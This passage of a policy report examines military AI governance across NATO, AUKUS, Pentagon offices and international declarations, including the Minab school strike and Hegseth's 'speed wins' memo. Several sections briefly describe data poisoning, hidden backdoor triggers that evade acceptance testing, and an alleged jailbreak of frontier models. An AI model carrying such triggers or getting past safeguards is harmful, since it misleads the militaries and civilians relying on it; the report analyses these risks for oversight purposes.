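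But the participants did not apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. They rejected even a nuclear explosion in the air, which may leave little or no fallout, partly because of the taboo on nuclear use and the precedent it would set. So the type of weapon can matter a great deal, and the workshop supports only the narrower conclusion that AI has not acquired a taboo of its own. The workshop was also a single discussion in Washington about how NATO should respond, so it is weak evidence of how Moscow would react to an allied swarm.

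Kunertova also stresses that AI could still start a war by mistake. Under time pressure, officials may rely on outputs that somebody has tampered with, and they may be unable to tell tampering from an ordinary fault. Governments that respond to effects need to know what the effects were, so a faulty system that falsely reports a destroyed base could cause escalation even though nobody treats AI attacks as a special category.

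Kunertova recommends that allies agree in advance which attacks would trigger a response and delegate authority to commanders for cases where time is short. This would help speed up decisions among 32 governments, but it would also leave less time to discover that a report of an attack was false. She suggests that allies settle questions such as whether poisoning an adversary's data counts as an offensive cyber operation. Allies should settle that question before they try data poisoning, which Black and colleagues suggested they might do.

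### What NATO's AI strategy does and does not bind

NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off
- bias mitigation

In 2022, NATO members set up a Data and AI Review Board of national experts to turn the principles into practical standards. Its first major task was to write a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use to check their systems. The revised strategy of July 2024 takes account of generative AI and calls for a network of testing facilities across the alliance. Kunertova notes that it also encourages strategic foresight and more attention to how adversaries might use AI.

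The principles are political commitments. The board can advise a member and offer it a standard, but it can't inspect a national drone programme or block a purchase. Members' legal duties in this area come from the laws of war and national law, which would apply without the strategy. NATO can require compliance more directly when it buys a system for its own headquarters.

Technical standards may influence members more than the principles. A country is free to ignore a NATO standard, but its equipment may then fail to exchange data with everyone else's. The drawback, as ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* points out, is that whoever defines the standards controls how allies operate and upgrade their forces. That could well be a few large American suppliers.

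*Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* (ICDS, 2026), published by a research centre in Tallinn, describes how the Europeans assumed that American policy would stay within the agreed principles and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. The second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. The other members have no procedure for holding the United States to the principles, so they now have to check for themselves whether the weapons they buy comply.

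### AUKUS trials

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Pillar 1 provides Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers joint work on advanced technologies, including AI and autonomy. The British defence ministry told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the AI work covers force protection, precision targeting, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

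The ministry publicised the first trial in May 2023. British, Australian and American equipment worked as a single swarm to find military vehicles. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying. Such retraining is useful when, for example, the software fails to recognise a vehicle the enemy has modified. Engineers label some new images, train the model on them and send it back to the aircraft. But the new version has not been through the tests the old one passed, and if all three forces install it, any error in it will affect them all.

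Another trial, in Australia in late 2023, was closer to red-teaming. The partners subjected robotic vehicles to electronic attack and interfered with their satellite navigation to find weaknesses. In August 2024, drones from the three countries worked together to identify targets. The House of Commons Defence Committee said this was reportedly the first time Britain and its allies had used autonomy and AI sensing in a real-time military environment.

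These trials give partners direct experience of each other's software going wrong, which a trend report can't. They mainly concern tactical risk, though. A trial can establish whether a swarm finds the right vehicles, but not whether the swarm's appearance near a border would make a rival government put its missiles on alert. The partners would need to test that in a wargame in which somebody plays the rival.

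The partners are also developing a common AI framework for the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three fly. It relies on shared data standards, which Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command, thought might spread to NATO. Agreeing on standards early can avoid rework. An engineer at the arms company Lockheed Martin told MPs that Britain had often developed its own systems and then had to adopt its allies' standards anyway.

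#### Export controls and secrecy

Witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee that American export rules, especially the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, were a barrier to cooperation. The regulations cover technical information as well as finished weapons. An American engineer may need permission to explain a controlled targeting algorithm to a British colleague, and the British company may need permission to pass the work on to an Australian partner. A licence can take months, which may be too long for software that engineers want to change every week.

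In August 2024, the three governments announced that they were removing many of these licence requirements for trade among themselves. The American exemption applies only to approved organisations and excludes a list of sensitive technologies. The committee does not name a trial that the old rules stopped, so it is hard to tell how much those rules hindered trials or how much the reform has helped.

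The exemption does not make secret information available. If an American sensor fails to detect a type of camouflage, the British and Australian forces flying alongside it are among those who most need to know, but the US government has the usual reasons to keep the weakness secret.

Another difficulty was knowing who in Britain was responsible for the work. The trade association techUK told the committee that its members saw no "centre of gravity" for AI work in Britain's contribution to AUKUS. The ministry replied that the head of its Defence AI Centre led this work. The committee recommended that Britain start discussions with its AUKUS and NATO allies on common approaches to AI. It suggested data labelling, ethical use and skills as topics, but not escalation.

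### Assessing a system that an ally cannot inspect

Members of these groups contribute very unequal amounts. The United States has 60% of the world's top AI institutions, according to NATO STO. A witness told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain was estimated to invest twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany, but the committee found that the US and Chinese governments each spend more than four times as much on AI as Britain's. Smaller allies often have to assess systems that others designed, trained and run.

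In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, which are among the most capable AI models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the order a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The shutoff was brief, and Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown because the United States has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies.

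He is probably right about the motive, but a military planner has to worry about losing the service whatever the reason. Reiners also reports that the European Union's most senior digital official asked Washington for guarantees of access and received none. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States.

Allies also have unequal access to models for testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. During a government test, the model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. An ally without access would have struggled to judge how exposed its own networks were to attackers with a similar model. Britain was better placed, but its access depended on an American decision.

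An ally with access to a system can learn a fair amount about it without seeing its inner workings. If a ministry runs 3,000 independent tests of a target-recognition model and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of passing every test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

This result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and an adversary will look for different ones. Kunertova describes how attackers can hide triggers in training data to make a model misbehave. If the trigger is an unusual marking on a vehicle, and none of the 3,000 images contains it, the tests provide no evidence about it. The result also becomes less reliable when the supplier updates the model. The ministry also cannot learn from tests whether a foreign government will allow the service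 to continue.

More access to a model would help a ministry test it. With a fixed copy on its own computers, the ministry can repeat its tests, examine the model's internal workings and keep the system running if relations deteriorate. With records of the training data and of failures in other countries, it would also know where to look. Awkwardly, European ministries can examine some Chinese models more thoroughly than the best American ones, because Chinese companies publish the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Even with the weights, an examiner may not find a hidden trigger.

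Kunertova wants NATO to hide the workings of sensitive AI systems from adversaries while preserving accountability within the alliance. This is sensible but difficult, because each additional ally that can inspect a system gives adversaries another place to steal it from. The owner will therefore be tempted to keep allies out too. The three AUKUS partners can probably manage this problem more easily than NATO's 32 members.

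An ally can therefore assess how a closed system behaves in situations the ally has thought of, and should not claim much more than that. If it cannot get better access, it can limit what the system is allowed to do. A ministry might use a foreign model to sort maintenance records but not to warn of a missile attack.

### Has a shared finding changed a national decision?

National governments control nearly all of NATO's forces, so a shared finding about risk has little effect until a ministry changes a plan, a purchase or a rule because of it. Such changes are difficult to trace from outside because ministries often keep them secret, and there may be several reasons for the ones they announce.

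The 2024 export reform is the best public example of joint work changing national decisions, because three governments changed their own rules so that they could cooperate. The problem they had identified was an obstacle to building and sharing weapons, so the reform is not evidence that the partners have reduced any strategic risk. It might increase one by speeding up the spread of new weapons.

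The effect of Kunertova's study is hard to judge because it came out only in March 2026, and allies may well keep secret any thresholds they agree on for responding to AI-enabled attacks. The effect of one of the STO's suggestions is easier to check. In 2025 the STO noted that many allies had no national strategy for quantum technology and proposed that they write one. Researchers could count how many have done so since, and ask the officials involved whether they would have written one anyway.

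## The Pentagon's long-range assessment office and its AI futures committee

America's allies depend heavily on its weapons and its AI, so a strategic risk that the Pentagon overlooks will probably surprise them too. For half a century, the Pentagon's main source of long-range warnings was a small unit called the Office of Net Assessment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed it in March 2025. Nine months later, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI.

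### The Office of Net Assessment

Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then the secretaries of state and defense, agreed to create the office in 1973 to compare American and Soviet military strength. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) recounts that founding director Andrew Marshall ran it for over four decades and told staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom. The office sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that nobody in between could block or weaken them. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, or at most about $1 in every $42,000 of the Pentagon's budget.

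CNAS most stresses a success from the 1990s, when most people in Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community as it became more integrated. Marshall's analysts studied China's leaders and concluded that they wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. The office later championed a concept for war with China called Air-Sea Battle. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the concept: stealthy bombers and submarines would carry out a "blinding campaign" against China's long-range surveillance radar, and a larger naval assault would follow.

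The analysts noticed China early, by CNAS's account several decades ahead of events. It is less clear how much they changed policy, because by the time the Pentagon made China its priority, anyone could see the Chinese navy growing. The office also ran thousands of wargames and produced a large number of studies, many of them highly classified. Outsiders therefore can't count how many of its warnings proved wrong, and without that count one famous success is weak evidence of skill.

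Air-Sea Battle also raises concerns about strategic stability. A nuclear-armed state that loses its radar in the first hours of a war may be unable to tell whether a nuclear strike is coming. Analysts who look for a military advantage can therefore recommend something that makes a crisis more dangerous. To avoid this, they would have to treat the rival's fear as a danger to their own side.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, called the office "wasteful and ineffective". Others complained that it neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats. That criticism seems unfair, since much of the rest of the Pentagon was working on those wars. Grassley's complaint is harder to dismiss, because some studies went to only one or two readers, so Congress could hardly judge whether they were worth the money. The office's influence also depended on who was defense secretary.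 Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, but another secretary could leave the studies unread.

#### Closure and partial return

Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on 13 March 2025 reassigning the office's staff, cancelling its research contracts and giving the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office "consistent with" Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges.

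*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, argues that the office was closed partly for political reasons. The day after the memo, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS also warns that the closure could tip the military competition in China's favour. That is a lot to attribute to the loss of a dozen people, since intelligence agencies and think tanks also study China. Its concern about independence is more convincing, because analysts who have seen a defence secretary close an office may start to write what the next secretary wants to read.

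In October 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The OSD Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the Pentagon's own list, still placed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in August 2026. That section also includes a privacy post that Hegseth had demoted but not abolished, so the entry is consistent with the Post's report. The loss of rank may matter more than the loss of money, because a dozen analysts can work on a smaller budget, but the office's main advantage was that its warnings went directly to the Pentagon's top leadership.

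### What Congress ordered in section 1535

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the defense secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the defence policy law that the U.S. Congress passes each year, and the FY2026 act took effect in December 2025.

The committee has two co-chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the second most senior American military officer, who is the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries responsible for weapons purchases, research, intelligence and the budget. The Secretary of Defense may add others.

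The committee has four tasks concerning the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI:

- It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks.
- It must analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons. This covers frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chips and the infrastructure they would need.
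- It must study how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect future commanders, including their training and doctrine.
- It must develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ethical and technical limits, ways for people to override the systems, and measurable goals that the Pentagon can use in its budgets.

The committee must also assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and propose ways to defend against it. This is close to net assessment because the same people must examine both sides, but Congress did not ask them to compare the two or say who is ahead.

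The co-chairs must convene the committee at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Section 1535 contains nothing about allies, escalation or strategic stability, which are important to strategic risk. The list of required members also omits the Under Secretary for Policy, whose staff deal with allies and international security. The defence secretary could correct this by appointing the under secretary. Otherwise, the committee could finish every task without asking how a rival would react to American AI, or whether Britain and Japan see the same dangers.

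Congress also left AGI undefined. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's definition, a hypothetical system that can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities "across any task". By that standard, a model that does excellent research but struggles with a simple picture puzzle is not AGI, even if it could help an enemy design a weapon. The committee would do better to base its policies on what a system can do, so its members don't have to agree on when AGI has arrived.

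### A committee without staff or money

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, so any resources must come from what the Pentagon already has. The committee's members also have full-time jobs running the armed services and the Pentagon's largest departments.

Such a committee could fail if its members sent deputies, who then sent their own deputies. The people in the room would be unable to commit money or settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force, so they would write a report that covered each point in the law and left the disagreements for later. Basumallik and colleagues fear roughly this outcome, and calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. If each meeting lasted two hours, its members would spend six to eight hours together on the future of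 AI. By comparison, a dozen full-time analysts would do ten person-years of work in the ten months between the deadline for setting up the committee and the deadline for its report.

The committee has one advantage over the Office of Net Assessment, which could advise but not decide. The committee's members control budgets, purchases and training, so they could order manual drills themselves if they became convinced that crews were losing the ability to work without AI. Basumallik and colleagues mention that the Pentagon has used earlier committees to prompt action on software and autonomous systems. The committee would probably work best with a small permanent staff, and the downgraded assessment office would be an obvious source.

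Congress can also apply pressure. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. Such pressure will matter most after the report, because the committee then continues for 11 months without having to produce anything. Its members could use the time to put their findings into practice or could stop paying attention.

By 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or that it had met. The Pentagon may still have followed the law, since nobody has to announce either event. The report due at the end of January 2027 will be a better test. If the committee first met in the autumn of 2026, the report will be based on one or two meetings.

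In June, a member of Congress made a more demanding proposal, calling for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Its staff would run wargames on AGI crises and write response plans, and a dedicated team would monitor China's progress. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The chief AI officer would have a year to plan how to build the findings into war plans.

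Harrigan's proposal deals with several weaknesses of section 1535 because it covers who does the work and what happens to the results, but it would still leave allies out. Harrigan also asks officials to consider a secret, centralised Pentagon project to build AGI, which could frighten rivals into racing harder. That risk would be a good subject for one of the proposed wargames.

### The offices that would have to act on a warning

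If the committee warns in January 2027 that officers are trusting AI recommendations too readily, someone will have to write new guidance, test the systems with real crews and check that units follow the rules. The Pentagon has offices for this work, but it has been cutting some of them and has left posts in others empty.

#### Responsible AI

The Pentagon adopted a plan for responsible AI in 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report on the plan by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The division in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. In April, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete.

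The Pentagon had finished 35 efforts in nearly four years, or about nine a year. At that pace the rest would take until mid-2029, and they may be harder. A working council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. That was a reasonable use of three people's time, but it shows how a new technology can divert a small team from the plan it was hired to carry out.

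The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter. Neither would be expensive, and seven more salaries would cost a tiny fraction of what the Office of Net Assessment did.

#### Independent testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed forces rely on them. In the May 2025 Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept 30 civilian positions and ordered that the other civilians receive dismissal notices within a week. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

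GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what followed the staff cuts. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025. That is about two per civilian employee before the cuts and almost six afterwards, assuming that all the civilians reviewed programmes. Staff told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

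Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that two Democrats in Congress called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. The saving is 0.4% of that sum. If both figures are annual, the cuts would lose money once weaker testing caused more than 0.4% of the spending to be wasted, even without counting the lives at stake. But nobody has published an estimate of how much waste the old office prevented, so the comparison shows only that the saving is small relative to the spending the office oversaw.

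The Pentagon has since stopped publishing the office's weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). This also hurts allies. A European ministry that buys an American weapon could once read a public report on its faults, but now it has to ask the Pentagon or the manufacturer, or test the weapon itself.

Congress has protected one part of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the secretary must certify specified matters to Congress before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support weapons tests. These teams would be among those best placed to discover that an attacker can tamper with an AI system's data.

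#### The AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which includes the responsible AI division, lost its chief technology officer's post and many senior and technical staff in 2025, DefenseScoop reported. That August, the Pentagon moved the office, which had reported to the Pentagon's top leadership, under the research and engineering department. Former officials told Breaking Defense (2025) that the move looked like a demotion. One of them was Michael Horowitz, whom the RAND study had quoted comparing AI rules to a coordination problem.

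The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. But it makes documents harder to follow, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond today's.

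The redesigned website is a more serious problem because it lists only two of the office's leaders, fewer than earlier versions did. Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. An ally or a member of Congress who finds a fault in Maven needs to know whom to call.

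### The case for speed

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 gives the reasoning behind many of these choices. It includes the phrase "speed wins" and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

The argument for speed has some force, because a rival that adopts AI first may find targets sooner, make decisions faster and learn from experience that a slower force lacks. Losing a war as a result could do far more harm than a faulty system. People without AI make mistakes too, so people also die when a useful tool is delayed. Advocates of speed could even cite the GAO's figures, because an oversight plan that is only half finished after four years may be a poor reason to hold up a weapon.

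In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced AI models quickly. Congress had given a separate Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. The revised purchasing rules were therefore due about eight months before the assessment framework.

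The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have fewer. A tool that advises a small group of officers on missile warnings, for example, could fall below the threshold.

#### Replies to the memo

Hegseth compares the total risk on each side, but officials usually have to decide whether to run one check on one system. To use invented numbers, if moving slowly everywhere added 100 units of expected harm and imperfect alignment added 40, the memo's claim would be true. But a two-week test of one targeting tool might add 0.1 units through delay and remove 2 by catching errors. In that case, an official would be wrong to skip the test because of the memo.

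Others argue that safety and speed conflict less than the memo implies. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". A fast system is no use to a commander if it identifies the wrong building. The Pentagon itself has presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people use tools more readily when they know the tools' limits. Many tests do help in this way, but others delay useful systems, and somebody has to decide which are worth the delay.

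Congress wants officials to decide this case by case, at least on security. Another part of the same law requires them to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risks such as data poisoning. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that a department whose leaders have already declared the outcome will weigh these carefully.

The memo also covers only American risks. If Chinese planners reason in the same way, each side will skip checks because it expects the other to. Both could then have less reliable weapons without either gaining a lead. An American president can't solve this alone, which is one reason the United States launched an international declaration on responsible military AI in 2023.

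### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known early rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require manual control of the weapon. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person might assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously.

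An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before it is used in operations. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Under Secretary for Policy take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the purchasing chief for the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

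A short war could end within thirty days, but the notice still creates a record that Congress can use, and an official who has to sign a written reason may think harder about the decision. The two co-chairs of the AI futures committee also have central roles in this procedure, so they could apply the committee's findings directly to new weapons.

The directive covers weapons, so software that recommends targets for people to approve, and for others to strike with ordinary missiles, probably falls largely outside its reviews. This gap became more important in 2026.

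### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

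Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time, although Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over contract terms that month. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

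None of these statements establishes the cause. Palantir has an interest in the outcome, and software can work as designed while displaying an old record. Amodei's point about the human decision would still hold if a person had approved a bad recommendation in seconds. The anonymous officials may be right, but they may also prefer to blame a machine, or a rival department's data, for their own error.

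The speed of the campaign is only weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the site. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. But military planners often prepare target lists long before a war, so an officer may have checked the site carefully months earlier. It is also possible that no officer checked it at all.

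The possible causes also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, officers using paper maps could have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to check old records before a strike. If the software ranked the school as a likely military site, engineers need to find out why. If someone raised a warning and nobody acted, the fault lies in the chain of command. All three could have contributed. To tell them apart, investigators would need the age of the data, a log of what Maven displayed, the time each officer spent on the decision, and any warnings people sent. Palantir may hold some of the software logs, but only the Pentagon is likely to have the rest.

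The Pentagon had recognised the danger years before. It had a directive on human judgment and a plan for responsible AI, but it had not finished carrying out the plan when the war began. The division in charge had three staff that month. Seven more people probably would not have saved the school, because the division writes guidance and organises meetings and doesn't review targets in a war. Realistic tests of whether officers accept Maven's recommendations too readily would have been more likely to expose the problem, if over-reliance on AI was the cause.

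## International declarations on responsible military AI

When rival states skip checks on military AI to keep up with each other, one remedy is for them to agree on which checks to carry out. Governments have tried since 2020 to agree on good practice before military AI becomes widespread. They have used three main forums: the AI Partnership for Defense, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). All three depend on voluntary cooperation, and many states would prefer a treaty.

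### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020. The other delegations came from Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden (JAIC, 2020). They spent two days discussing ethical principles for military AI and how to apply them when building software. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which replaced the JAIC in 2022, said in a notice that the partnership had 16 members by 2025 (CDAO, 2025).

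The partnership exists to exchange advice, so its members take on no obligations and nobody checks what they do after a meeting. In Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021), Stephanie Culberson, who ran the JAIC's international policy, hoped to develop a way to assess whether members were ready for AI, and admitted that ministries mostly handled their data "not very well". The CDAO does not mention such an assessment in its accounts of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings, and without one outsiders can't tell whether the members have improved.

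Members of the AI Partnership for Defense (PfD) discussed data quality in 2023. In October 2024 they met in person for the first time and held tabletop exercises on responsible AI, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). The June 2025 meeting was about finding good uses for AI and turning prototypes into working tools. These meetings may well reduce tactical risk, because a ministry that hears how another mislabelled its training images can avoid the same mistake. But the CDAO lists no session on escalation, and no rival states attend.

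The CDAO does not appear to have publicised a meeting since June 2025, two months before its demotion.

### The Political Declaration

The United States announced the Political Declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland research centre that hosted their first meeting. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) names Britain, Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic among the endorsers. China and Russia did not join.

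Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through the text line by line. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop it. It contains ten measures, under which states should, among other things:

- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use AI lawfully
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications
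- train the people who use a system or approve its use
- give each system an explicit, well-defined purpose, and test it for that purpose throughout its life
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

Under the declaration, an air force that buys software to find missile launchers in satellite images of deserts would record that purpose, test the software on desert images, and teach officers where it tends to fail. If a commander later wanted to use it over cities, engineers would have to test it again. The measures apply not only to autonomous weapons but also to software that only advises people and to software for payroll and promotions.

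Enforcement is much weaker, because the declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Endorsing states should also keep records that auditors can follow. Steene and Jenks explain that these auditors are the state's own defence staff, so an ally with doubts about a system gains no right to see its test results.

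Most of the measures address failures in a state's own systems. None is a confidence-building measure between rivals, although well-tested systems would prevent some of the accidents that could start a crisis.

#### The working groups

At the first meeting, in March 2024, representatives of 46 endorsing states and 14 observers set up three groups to work out the details over the following year. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes how they divided the work. The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which covers testing, well-defined uses and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led a group on accountability, which covers training and documentation. Austria led a group on oversight, including legal reviews and bias.

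It is difficult to find out what the groups produced because the governments met behind closed doors so that officials could speak frankly about their problems. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a recording of an event for diplomats, advertises expert exchanges, shared practices and help for states with less experience. A published testing standard or a model legal review would be better evidence of progress than these activities. The states planned a second full meeting for 2025, but it is unclear whether they held it.

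American policy has also changed since 2024, when Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said it was important that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records that by January 2026 the Pentagon had specified that responsible AI meant using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon can follow both this rule and the declaration, because the rule concerns what suppliers may forbid and the declaration is mostly about what armed forces should check. But allies can no longer assume that American officials mean the same thing as they do by "responsible AI".

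### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which include governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit has produced a non-binding document for states to endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) compares the support for the three documents, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the states that endorsed the latest one.

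| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Declined | Declined |

In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) writes that China also stayed out in 2023. RSIS is probably right that China joined that year, because Waldersee treats the documents from The Hague and Seoul as a single "blueprint".

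The drop in support is smaller than it looked in February, because ten more states signed after the summit. But the group has become narrower. Of the 45 states on the Spanish list, 24 belong to NATO. Russia, India and Israel did not sign. Neither did Poland or the three Baltic states, although Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which also border Russia, did.

#### What states signed in A Coruña

According to Just Security, the Seoul document had little detail on how to put its actions into practice. The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) is more specific. It invites states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, write testing requirements into their procurement rules, keep audit trails, report incidents, and appoint a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer.

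It also deals with strategic risk more directly than the Political Declaration does. The text lists miscalculation, loss of control and escalation as dangers, and warns that progress towards AGI may outpace methods for checking AI. To reduce misunderstandings, states could share their policies and review methods, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

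All of these measures are voluntary, and the drafters added qualifications such as "where consistent with national security" and "where feasible". The text has no reporting deadline and no procedure for checking what states do. A government could endorse it, briefly consider a hotline, decide against one and still have done what it agreed to do.

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, signatures fell partly because the text had improved by becoming more specific. A vague document with 60 endorsements is not obviously more useful than a specific one with 45, although losing the support of both superpowers is a serious drawback.

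#### Why the major powers declined

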